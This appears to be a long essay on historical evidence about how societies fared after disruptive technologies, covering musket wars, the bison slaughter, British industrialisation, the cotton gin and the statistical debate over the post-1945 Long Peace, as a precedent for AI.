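Muskets gave Māori tribes little advantage at first. At Moremonui in about 1807, Ngāti Whātua men with traditional weapons ambushed and defeated Ngāpuhi men with muskets, according to *The musket-wars period*, an article in Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia. Tribes with only a few guns used them mainly to frighten their opponents. In 1821, however, the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika came home from England and Sydney with several hundred muskets and attacked rivals who had hardly any.

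Other tribes then had to arm themselves. According to Te Ara, they paid for muskets with pigs and potatoes, and had to produce far more of both until they had enough guns. Many tried to avoid fighting through diplomacy, gifts, arranged marriages or flight, according to Steve Watters's online history of the wars. Perhaps 20,000 people died, directly or indirectly, out of a population that NZHistory puts at about 100,000. Many others became slaves or refugees.

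The timing and the arms race make it hard to believe that the wars would have been as deadly without muskets, but they weren't the only cause. Some historians give the potato, another import, almost as much weight, because it fed war parties on long campaigns.

Māori did adapt, developing tactics for firearms and redesigning their fortified villages to protect the people inside. Easy victories became rarer once every tribe had muskets, and Māori later used what they had learned against British troops. A historian who treated Māori as one people could describe this as a successful adjustment within a generation.

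The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, were too few in 1835 to appear even in Butcher and Griffiths's list of states. Keane recounts in *Musket wars* that two displaced Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded and conquered the islands that year. Moriori custom forbade killing, and the islanders did not fight back. Massacre, slavery and disease reduced their number from roughly 1,700 to about 100 by 1862. Their descendants live in New Zealand today.

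### The loss of the bison

On the Great Plains of North America, technology helped destroy the bison that many Native nations relied on. These nations had adapted successfully to an earlier import, the horse, which made them better bison hunters and more dependent on bison.

Around 1871, European tanners worked out how to turn bison hides into leather tough enough for industrial uses. The economist M. Scott Taylor has argued that their demand for hides drove the slaughter. Railways brought hunters in and carried hides out, and some passengers paid to shoot bison from moving trains, as *The End of the Buffalo Hunt* describes. Government policy also contributed, since nobody enforced limits on hunting and some army officers welcomed the slaughter as a way to force Native people onto reservations.

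Hunters brought the bison close to extinction in less than two decades. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2024) estimates the effects by comparing nations that had relied on bison with other Indigenous nations. People in the bison nations had once been among the tallest in the world, but those born after the herds had gone no longer had any advantage in height. In the early 1900s, the share of children who died was 16 percentage points higher in these nations than in the others.

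The gap in income has lasted even longer. In their working paper, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022) found that income per person in bison nations averaged 28% lower from the later twentieth century to the present. Differences in farmland or self-government could not explain this, and neither could the Dawes Act, an 1887 law that divided reservations into private plots. The economists suggest that people had too little access to credit to take up new kinds of work or move elsewhere.

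IFLScience quotes the researchers as saying that societies usually soften large economic shocks by adjusting over time. They therefore accept something close to the adaptation argument as a general rule and treat the bison nations as an exception. Their comparison of the bison nations with other Indigenous nations probably understates the harm that settlers and their technology did, because the other nations had also lost land. It is weaker evidence that the harm was inevitable. If lack of credit held people back, government loans might have prevented some of it.

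Incomes in the nations that had depended on bison have almost certainly grown since 1900, and a writer who looked only at that growth could conclude that they adjusted slowly but successfully. The loss is visible only in a comparison with nations that had not depended on bison.

### How premodern states aged

Earlier states provide many more endings to study. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied survival analysis to states, a method also used to study patient deaths and machine breakdowns. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), their main sample was 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and they also used 291 societies from Seshat, a historical database.

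Survival analysis estimates the risk that a state of a given age will end within, say, the next year. If the risk is the same at every age, a state that has lasted 200 years is as likely as a new one to survive another century. An earlier study of 42 empires found this pattern. Scheffer and colleagues found instead that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a state's risk of ending starts at 0.2% a year, rises steadily to 0.8% at age 200 and stays there. A new state would have about a 70% chance of lasting its first century, while a state that had reached 200 would have about a 45% chance of lasting another. If modern states followed the same pattern, the age of British or American institutions would not be a reason to expect them to survive the next shock.

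Survivorship bias may account for part of this result. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024), which describes the database behind the main sample, counts a polity as a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma, so a kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might not qualify. Kemp also excluded polities whose dates were too uncertain, and short-lived states leave fewer inscriptions to date them by. If the database is missing many early deaths, it makes young states look safer than they were. Seshat shows the same rise in risk, but it probably has the same gaps.

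The study provides little evidence about technology. The database records when states ended but not why, and it counts a conquest, a coup, a new dynasty or a full collapse as an ending. Even Rome's change from republic to empire can count as one. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Kemp worked on the database, planned to add the causes later. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the risk rises because of environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Their sample also stops in 1800, before steam power had spread far. To find out whether gunpowder, for example, shortened the lives of states, researchers would need to know when it reached each one and whether the risk rose afterwards.

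Archaeologist Tim Kohler, another of the study's authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often only triggers, whose effect depends on conditions inside a society. New weapons could work the same way.

### When the end of a state helps its people

Luke Kemp, who also worked on that study, questions whether the collapse of a state is always a failure. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that large hierarchical societies, which he calls Goliaths, become more unequal as they prosper. Their citizens then stop cooperating, and a drought, disease or invasion can make the society collapse (argument summarised in The Irish Times, 2025).

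Kings, priests and warriors lost power when states collapsed, but Kemp argues that life was often better for ordinary people, according to The Tyee (2025). One of his examples is the collapse of states around the eastern Mediterranean in about 1200 BC, when Greeks lost the writing system Linear B. Scribes had used it mostly for palace accounts, so farmers who no longer had to deliver grain and wool to the palace may not have missed it.

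If Kemp is right, a list of dead states overstates how often people suffered, which helps the optimists. But his argument also makes a list of surviving states weaker evidence of success, because a state can survive by exploiting its people. Resilience quotes an estimate that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire had reached about three quarters of its theoretical maximum.

Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* gives a different reason not to treat every state death as a loss. It presents the births and deaths of European states as a kind of creative destruction, in which more effective states tended to win wars and better institutions spread. This may be true of Europe over several centuries, but the argument measures the benefit mainly by the winners' institutions and would be hard to apply to the Moriori.

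Kemp's claim is also hard to test. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that Kemp himself acknowledges that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. The missing include nearly all the ordinary people his claim is about. Bones and houses from after a collapse mainly show how the survivors lived. Survivors may have eaten better partly because so many others had died, as after the Black Death.

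The collapse of Somalia's government in 1991 is better documented but no less disputed. Kemp thinks Somalis were better off without their dictatorship, according to the Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse*. Lemke emphasises that the collapse gave armed groups a safe haven and unsettled the Horn of Africa for decades. A famine killed more than 200,000 people in the first two years, so any gain came later and went to those who survived.

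According to Nick Mattiske's review, *5000 Years of Civilisation Laid Bare*, Kemp thinks a global collapse today would be catastrophic because the world is so interconnected, and most people could no longer count on being better off afterwards. A Bronze Age farmer could keep growing barley when the palace fell, but few people in a modern city could feed themselves if the supply of food, fuel and electricity stopped.

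## Who lost inside the countries that adapted

Britain and the United States both survived as states, and both were growing rich while Native nations lost the bison. They are the best evidence for the claim that technology leaves people better off. But the usual figures compare one generation with its grandchildren, so they give little information about the people who were already working when the machines arrived.

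### British wages from 1780 to 1840

*Engels' pause* (2009), by the economic historian Robert Allen, gave its name to the wage stagnation that Transformer mentions. The name refers to Friedrich Engels, who published a book on English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage, meaning pay adjusted for prices, rose by only 12%. From 1800 to 1830, when manufacturers were adopting the famous inventions, real wages did not grow at all. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

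Allen thinks the pause was part of how industrialisation worked. New machines raised the demand for capital, and the profit rate roughly doubled, to over 20%. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and wages began to keep pace with output once investment caught up with the technology. Other economists blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, Parliament could have shortened the pause by repealing the Corn Laws sooner.

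The figures are also disputed. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the growth in output per worker as 39%. The 12% figure for wage growth comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein. Allen's own series uses a different cost-of-living index and gives 18%. Gregory Clark found much faster growth, as did Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. The table lists these estimates and the gain each would imply over a 30-year working life if wages had grown steadily.

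| Estimate | Real wage growth, 1780–1840 | Growth over 30 years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 6% |
| Allen | 18% | 9% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 16% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 21% |

Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates. But both men rely on Feinstein's data for money wages, so their judgements aren't fully independent. Even if Clark is right, the gain over a working life was less than half the 49% that the same calculation gives for 1840 to 1900.

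Crafts also disputes the idea that factory owners took a growing share of income from workers. He found that pay, adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced, rose by 40% between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 44%. Labour's share of national income barely changed, and profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. But although cotton cloth and other manufactures became much cheaper, workers spent most of their pay on food and rent. Adjusted for the prices of what they bought, their pay rose by only 27% over the same seventy years.

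### Spinners and handloom weavers

The average wage can rise while whole trades collapse. The first large trade to collapse was hand spinning, which women did in cottages across England. Ormerod writes in *Warnings on AI from the Industrial Revolution* that the work needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton fell from about 50,000 hours in the mid-eighteenth century to 300 hours by 1800. Allen (2017) writes in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that wool alone employed most of the women in the country by 1770. The spinners were probably the largest group that British machines displaced, yet popular histories give far more space to the Luddites.

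Machine spinning at first benefited weavers greatly, because more of them were needed to turn the cheap yarn into cloth. Their numbers grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, roughly one British worker in 25. In their best years, from 1793 to 1817, they earned on average 93% more than they would have under the old pattern of pay.

The weavers' prosperity helped to end their trade. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. It could compete only because handloom weavers' wages had risen so much, factories ran longer hours and employed women at lower pay, and a new machine prepared the thread. By Allen's calculations, if weavers had still earned what they did around 1770, the loom would have had to run twice as fast to compete, and inventors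 took nearly twenty more years to reach that speed. Between about 1815 and 1845, the share of cotton cloth woven on power looms rose from 5% to 95%.

Weavers' pay collapsed years before most of their jobs disappeared. Crafts reports that they earned 75 pence a week in 1770, 276 in 1805 and 75 again in 1830. Even if prices fell by a fifth after 1805, a week's pay in 1830 bought only about a third as much as in 1805. The number of weavers kept growing for fifteen years after their pay peaked, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. Someone who learned to weave at 15 in 1805 would have been 40 when pay was back at 75 pence and 60 when the trade had almost gone.

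Machine spinning had created the weavers' high pay, so what they lost was partly a windfall. But most of the weavers of 1820 had entered the trade during the boom and had no earlier livelihood to return to. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) accept that industrialisation raised living standards in the long run, but emphasise that the weavers had few other options. The factories that replaced them hired fewer people, at lower wages and in dangerous conditions.

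### Deaths in the cities

Many people who left failing trades moved to industrial cities, where wages were higher but life expectancy was lower. The statistician William Farr calculated that life expectancy at birth in 1841 was 45 in rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in Britain's largest provincial cities fell from about 35 in the 1820s to about 30 in the 1830s and 1840s, and did not clearly pass its earlier level until the 1870s. The fall is less certain than the low level in the 1840s because England began registering deaths nationally only in 1837.

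National life expectancy stayed at around 40 throughout these decades, but this average obscures the low figures in the cities, which mainly reflect the deaths of infants and young children. Engels reported that more than half of working-class children in Manchester died before they were five. Evidence from wages and from later generations is therefore subject to survivorship bias, even in the most successful country of the period, because these children did not live long enough to earn wages or to have grandchildren who could benefit from the recovery.

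Machines were to blame only indirectly, because industry drew far more people into large cities, which had been deadly since ancient Rome. The immediate causes were crowding and dirty water, and local taxpayers often resisted paying for sewers. London built its main sewers only after the mid-nineteenth-century cholera epidemics, and Parliament passed its most important public health act in 1875. British institutions took about two generations to adapt to industrial cities.

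### Slavery and the cotton gin

Britain's mills got most of their raw cotton from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. Short-staple cotton, the only kind that grew well inland, has sticky seeds, and one person could clean only about a pound a day by hand. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a gin, a machine with wire teeth that pulled the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds. A worker using it could clean about fifty pounds a day.

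The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton but not in planting, hoeing or picking it. Cheaper cleaning made cotton profitable across a huge area, much of it land that the United States took from Native nations, and made each additional field worker more valuable to planters. American cotton output grew roughly a thousandfold between 1790 and 1860. The enslaved population rose from about 700,000 to nearly four million, although Congress had banned the import of captives from 1808. Owners and traders forced about a million people to move from the older slave states to the new cotton lands, often separating them from their families.

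Whitney's gin was one of several causes. Slavery was already profitable in rice and tobacco, and British mills wanted so much cotton that somebody else would probably have built a suitable gin within a few years. Rivals soon produced their own versions. But the inland cotton boom required some machine of this kind. Slavery lasted until 1865, when a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers ended it.

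The cotton gin increased the demand for workers by making cotton cheaper, as optimists often say labour-saving machines can. This was a disaster for the enslaved workers, because they didn't own their labour. The gin is also an awkward case for Kulveit and colleagues' view that people keep some influence as long as the powerful need them. Planters needed enslaved workers more with every decade, and Southern states responded with harsher laws, including bans on teaching them to read.

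### Textile workers in India

The same British mills took markets from Indian spinners and weavers. India was a leading exporter of cloth in the early eighteenth century, but by the middle of the nineteenth it had lost all of its export market and much of its home market (Clingingsmith and Williamson 2008, *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*). The working paper *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* puts India's share of world industrial output at about 25% in 1750 and 2% in 1900.

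India's output probably shrank by about two thirds over those 150 years. A country's share can also fall because others are growing, but for India's output to have stayed level, world output would have had to grow more than twelvefold. The economic historian Paul Bairoch, who produced the best-known estimates, put the growth at about fourfold.

Clingingsmith and Williamson attribute the decline of India's textile industry to both India's own troubles and British competition. As the Mughal Empire broke up and droughts became more frequent, grain became more expensive, so textile workers needed higher money wages to eat. This made their cloth less competitive abroad. They think these problems explain most of the decline before about 1810. After that, the falling price of British factory cloth mattered more. This account weakens the popular story that power looms alone ruined Indian industry.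 Other historians stress that many Indian handloom weavers survived by using cheap imported yarn, though that yarn ruined the women who had spun by hand.

Indian textile workers also had little chance of protection. Britain had banned most Indian printed cottons in 1721, which sheltered its own industry for half a century. By the time British factory cloth reached India in large quantities, the East India Company governed much of the country and did not intend to protect Indian weavers in the same way.

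### Telephone operators in the United States

These records count workers in a trade but seldom follow the same people from one job to the next. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) does so for American telephone operators, one of the groups that Han mentions as evidence of successful adjustment. In 1920, operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T installed dial equipment that let callers connect their own calls. It usually converted a smaller city all at once, and the timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get them until 1939.

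Feigenbaum and Gross used this variation to compare operators in converted cities with operators elsewhere, and both groups with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Most women changed their names when they married, so the economists used family trees from a genealogy website to find them in the next census, ten years later. They focused on cities with no more than 100,000 people.

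After a conversion, operators were 8 percentage points less likely to be doing the same job at the next census, a drop of about a third. Women over 25 suffered most, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among former operators who were still working, conversion lowered the typical pay of their occupations by about 5% and made a move into a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely. The average losses would probably have been larger if fewer women had left paid work when they married.

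The next cohort did much better. Conversion immediately removed about 2% of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in a city, but their employment rate did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed such staff before, and others took lower-paid work in restaurants. The limited wage data show no general fall in pay. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand.

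The Cato Institute, which also published Schlott's article, carried a summary of this research, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*. In it, Feigenbaum and Gross say that fears for young women "proved to be misplaced" but warn that automation harmed the women it replaced. Both findings are well supported. The study therefore gives optimists good evidence about new entrants, but only for the loss of a single occupation, one city at a time, while other office work was growing.

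### A list of harmful transitions

A 2026 post, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, accepts that technology has brought great benefits in the long run but argues that the largest transitions harmed most of the people they first affected. Farming gave early farmers worse diets and more disease, and the post argues that it left people worse off for about 10,000 years. The harmful phase of industrialisation lasted closer to a century.

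To avoid relying on only these two examples, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. It listed farming, writing, metalworking, fossil-fuelled industry, and a combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When the author asked about their short-term effects, it listed mostly benefits, such as stronger tools. The author then asked whether there was a "plausible case" that each had been bad for most people at first, and it gave one for all five. For example, it said that early writing had mostly served palaces and tax collectors.

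The author calls this a leading question and adds that the chatbot knew the author's earlier work. The procedure provides very little evidence. Suppose a chatbot would always find a plausible case against a technology that had harmed most people, and would find one 95% of the time even if the technology hadn't. Five cases out of five would then favour the pessimistic view by only about 1.3 to 1. Lists of foolish panics have the same fault, but with examples selected to support the opposite conclusion.

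One of the post's main claims, that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, also looks wrong. Crafts puts textiles, metals and machine-making at only 13.4% of employment in 1851, and many of those people worked at home or in small workshops. If most British workers weren't in industries that machines had transformed, and average real wages rose slightly, it is hard to show that industrialisation harmed the majority. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that industrialisation ruined some large groups and gave most other workers little for two generations.

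The post also discusses vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration as exceptions that helped people almost immediately. The author suggests that technologies do more harm at first when they change how people produce things or organise themselves, because the powerful are best placed to use them. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the author formed it after sorting the cases. Commenters disputed some of the sorting, and one argued that electricity and telephones spread fairly smoothly.

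The author also has doubts about the sample. There have been so few transitions, and they differ so much, that almost any view of what makes AI special could outweigh the historical pattern. The final prediction is therefore modest. If superintelligent AI exists by 2040 and supporters of radical technology agree that the future has turned out at least moderately well, the author puts the odds at 2 to 1 that people will also widely agree there was a period when AI did more harm than good.

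### Later gains and slower change

Defenders of industrialisation can reply that its benefits were far larger than its harms. The average British wage bought more than twice as much in 1900 as in 1840, and the number of lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. Many children of poor families would have had better prospects than their parents. But these gains went mostly to people who had not borne the losses, and nobody asked the weavers or the enslaved whether they accepted the exchange.

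Cheaper goods add less to this reply than they seem to, because real wages already account for prices. Citing both rising real wages and cheap cloth as benefits to British workers partly counts the same gain twice. But cheap cloth also helped foreign buyers, including millions of poor people in India, who are not counted in British wage figures.

The strongest part of the reply concerns what would have happened without the machines. Britain's population grew by over 1% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have supported without falling wages. Crafts estimates that in earlier times the extra people would have lowered real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise in wages was a good result. But industrial jobs may have caused some of this population growth by letting people marry younger, in which case the machines contributed less than this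 comparison suggests.

Irish linen weavers avoided the machines and still stayed poor. By the 1840s power looms had nearly wiped out handweaving of cotton in Britain. They could have woven linen with minor changes, but linen makers in Ulster still used handlooms because labour was so cheap. An Irish weaver cost about six shillings a week, roughly what an English cotton weaver had earned in 1830 after wages collapsed. Ulster's manufacturers turned to power looms in the 1850s, when famine and emigration had reduced the number of workers and raised wages. Since low pay was the reason manufacturers hadn't adopted the machines earlier, this case doesn't prove that the lack of machines caused low pay, but handweaving clearly did little to protect Irish weavers from poverty.

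Parliament could also have let the looms spread and supported the people they displaced. Weavers petitioned for a minimum wage, and the House of Commons rejected it in 1808. The following year, Parliament awarded £10,000 to Edmund Cartwright, the inventor of an early power loom that never worked well enough to make money.

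## The statistical dispute over the Long Peace

Historians can use wage records to study what machines did to the weavers, but the claim that societies adapted to nuclear weapons rests on the absence of a war. Since 1945, no great powers have fought each other directly on the scale of the world wars. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the Long Peace in 1986. He did not mean that the world was peaceful, since the same decades brought a huge arms race and many devastating smaller wars.

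In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the Long Peace was part of a lasting decline in almost every kind of violence. He credited trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing revulsion against war. Analysts who shared his view noted that annual battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s, according to *Resources*, a news digest from the same period.

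The Long Peace is the main evidence that institutions adapted to the most destructive technology yet made. It is a strong precedent for optimists about AI if governments learned to control nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one if they were merely lucky.

### Heavy tails and quiet decades

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that a few wars kill far more people than all the others. He proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that wars far larger than the typical one are rare but still likely enough to matter.

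The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), estimates α at about 1.53 for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, wars above a given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. To illustrate, Clauset imagines that Americans have their present average height but their heights follow a power law. About 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured them in random order would meet long runs of tiny people and badly underestimate the average. Pinker accepted this point about war, and wrote that a war killing 100 million people was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

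Periods without a very large war are also hard to interpret because such wars are rare. As an illustration, if they started at random, once in 50 years on average, the expected number in 80 years would be 1.6, and the chance of having none would be e^(−1.6), or about 20%. If better institutions had cut the rate to one in 200 years, that chance would be about 67%. Eighty years without such a war would therefore favour the lower rate by about 3.3 to 1, which is some evidence for it but not enough to remove serious doubts.

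At the assumed rate of one major war every 50 years, a peace would have to last about 150 years before the chance of one that long fell to 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller gave the same figure at a conference in 2013. According to Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he thought we would have to wait 150 years after the last major war to know whether war had declined.

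### Analyses that find no change

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They counted civilians as well as soldiers, and included mass killings by Stalin's and Mao's governments. The distribution of death tolls had such a heavy tail that its average seemed to be infinite. No war can kill more people than exist, so they recalculated the average with the world's population as an upper limit.

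For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the estimated average was about 37 million deaths, compared with about 18 million in the recorded conflicts. The recorded average is probably too low because the worst wars are so rare that even two thousand years of history may not contain them.

Conflicts with more than 5 million deaths occurred about 93 years apart on average. If the rate were constant, sixty years without one would happen about half the time, so Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the recent absence of such wars proved nothing. Their average covers centuries when the world had far fewer people and few wars could have killed 5 million, so the normal gap in modern times is probably shorter. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled each death toll to today's population, the average gap fell to 35 years.

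They also tested the timing of large conflicts since 1500 and found no trend. In one passage they say, reasonably, that the data neither support nor refute a structural change in violence, but they end by saying that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for 500 years. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb says that the risk of violent conflict "has not been decreasing", but failing to detect a decline does not show that there was none.

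Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, using data from the Correlates of War project. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter by deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

Clauset tested whether chance could explain the difference between the violence of 1914–39 and the relative peace of 1940–2003. He simulated many histories, keeping the date of every war but giving each one a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003, although nothing in the simulation made war less likely. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914–39. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018), he calculated that the post-war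 pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. He estimates that if the underlying pattern of war has not changed, there is a 43% chance over a century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

The 62% figure depends on his having looked for a peaceful stretch anywhere in the simulated history. People who believe in the Long Peace can reply that they did not search for its starting date, because the bomb and the United Nations both arrived in 1945. There were 24 large wars in his 181 years. If they had fallen at random, the chance of five or fewer in the 64 years from 1940 would be about 10%. That is not significant by the usual standard, but it fits the view that nothing changed much less well than 62% does. However, a count that starts just after the outbreak of the worst war on record is bound to look peaceful by comparison.

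Clauset acknowledges that he can rule out only a dramatic change. Large wars became about half as frequent after 1939, and his test could not distinguish even that drop from chance. He told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might somewhat shorten the wait for a statistically significant trend.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller compared the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War, using mainly the same source as Clauset. He fitted a power law to the war sizes in each period and could not reject the hypothesis that both had the same slope, so he found no evidence that wars had become less likely to grow very large. He also measured how often states used force against one another, relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight, and found a clear fall only after the Cold War.

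Braumoeller concluded that a war deadlier than both world wars was "not at all unlikely" within his readers' lifetimes. Spagat (2023), in *The Decline of Conventional War*, pairs this warning with political scientist John Mueller's 1990 claim that war was becoming obsolete in the developed world. Both could be right, because a type of war can become much rarer without the worst possible war becoming any less deadly.

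### Analyses that find a decline

Other statisticians have looked for a change-point, a date that divides the wars into two groups with different patterns. They fit one model to the wars before each possible date and another to the wars after it, then test whether any pair fits the record better than a single model.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. They modelled wars of every size, while most earlier work had concentrated on the largest. They found evidence that deaths per war fell, with the change most likely in 1950.

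The date of the break is uncertain. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* describes an earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort that pointed to 1965. Hjort later told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that the break could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. If it came at the end of the Vietnam War, nuclear weapons had existed for thirty years before wars became less deadly.

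In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), the mathematician Brennen Fagan and his colleagues allowed for more than one break in the data. They found changes in the early to mid-nineteenth century, around the world wars and near the end of the Cold War. These changes count against the idea that one unchanging process produced all the wars since 1816. But they also suggest that deadlier and calmer periods have alternated, so the present calm need not be permanent.

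The strongest evidence of a decline comes from *After the Hemoclysm*, in which Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used a different list of wars. Their source, Project Mars, lists 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. It covers wars in which organised armies fought directly and at least 500 soldiers died, whether or not European governments recognised both sides as states. Between 1800 and 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 should have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of 49 or fewer would be less than 1 in 10,000.

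At the old rate, about 40 wars would have killed more than 4,178 soldiers, the median in the database, but 28 did. The chance of so few at that rate is about 3%. For the deadliest quarter of wars, Spagat and his colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown.

Two papers from 2026 address the question again, but neither adds much independent evidence. *Pi-Change* (2026) introduces a change-point method that can use prior knowledge about likely dates. It tests the method on Correlates of War data for 1816 to 2007, this time including civil and colonial wars, and the results lend some support to the Long Peace. But the analysis included 1914 and 1939 as prior information, so it did not independently identify the world wars as important.

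*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) combines battle deaths with the frequency of terms such as "anti-war" in printed books, an idea that Pinker suggested. If attitudes and deaths changed together, the books could help date the break, but the paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. People might use such terms more often because a war is going on, as many Americans did during the Vietnam War.

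### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from analysts testing wars of different sizes. Clauset looked for a decline in large wars, while Spagat and his colleagues got their clearest result by counting wars of all sizes. They also found that if wars above the median size had become 30% rarer, their method would have had less than an even chance of detecting the change. The largest wars are so few that their rate could have fallen considerably without anyone being able to prove it.

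This matters for the precedent because one might expect nuclear weapons to have affected the largest wars most. The evidence of a decline is weakest for those wars, which are the kind people feared after 1945, and strongest for small and medium wars, many of them between countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally.

The analysts also measure the size of wars differently. Pinker divides deaths by the world's population, which has grown about sevenfold since 1850. A million war deaths would have been about 80 per 100,000 people then, but would be about 12 per 100,000 today. Spagat and his colleagues find good evidence of a decline by this measure, even when they count only wars that killed the equivalent of at least about 200,000 people at today's population.

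Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that every extra person adds equally to the violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Braumoeller prefers to divide by the population of the countries that fought. Spagat and his colleagues compare their per-head measure with murder rates. India has more than twelve times as many murders as El Salvador, but in 2018 its murder rate was less than a sixteenth as high. Deaths per head are the right measure of the danger to an average person, but a poorer measure of whether governments can prevent huge wars, because population growth alone lowers the figure.

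Moving the break by a few years can also change the result. A peaceful period that starts in 1945 includes the Korean War, which killed at least 540,000 soldiers, while one limited to wars that began after 1950 leaves it out. In an earlier paper, Spagat and van Weezel tested both dates and found a decline only from 1950, and only in deaths per head. *After the Hemoclysm* then took 1950 as given, although earlier studies had chosen that date after examining many of the same wars. This probably makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, but a figure as low as 1 in 10,000 would still be low after allowing for a search over many dates.

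The gaps in the older data favour the pessimists, the reverse of what critics of the adaptation argument usually expect. The list of wars between states that Clauset used shows none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none involving China until 1884. This makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful and hides part of the later decline in war.

Battle deaths are also an imperfect measure of war. Tanisha Fazal has argued that better military medicine turned many deaths into injuries. Spagat and his colleagues reply that saving wounded soldiers really does make war less deadly. That is fair, but it doesn't show that governments became more reluctant to fight. They also point out that battle deaths leave out disease, which killed more American soldiers than combat did in every war before the Second World War. Project Mars lists only about 100,000 battle deaths for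 the Taiping rebellion, which killed tens of millions. So counting every death would probably make the decline look larger.

### The record to 2025

All these datasets end by 2015, and most end by 2011. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program has newer figures, and its records go back to 1946. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports that states were involved in 65 conflicts in 2025, the most on record. Eight of these were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. These eight included Russia's war with Ukraine and the fighting between Iran and Israel and between India and Pakistan. Thirteen of the 65 caused at least 1,000 battle deaths each, the highest number of such conflicts since 1992.

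Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including about 76,500 in attacks on civilians, mostly in Sudan. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, counts about 153,000 battle deaths that year, about 62% of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The total for 2022 was higher, at about 317,000 according to Poleg, in *Old/New*. The violence may be growing again, since Lebanon24's *العالم أمام رقم مقلق.. 2025 عام الحروب الأكثر دموية منذ عقود* reports that Uppsala's provisional count for the first four months of 2026 was nearly double that for the same months of 2025.

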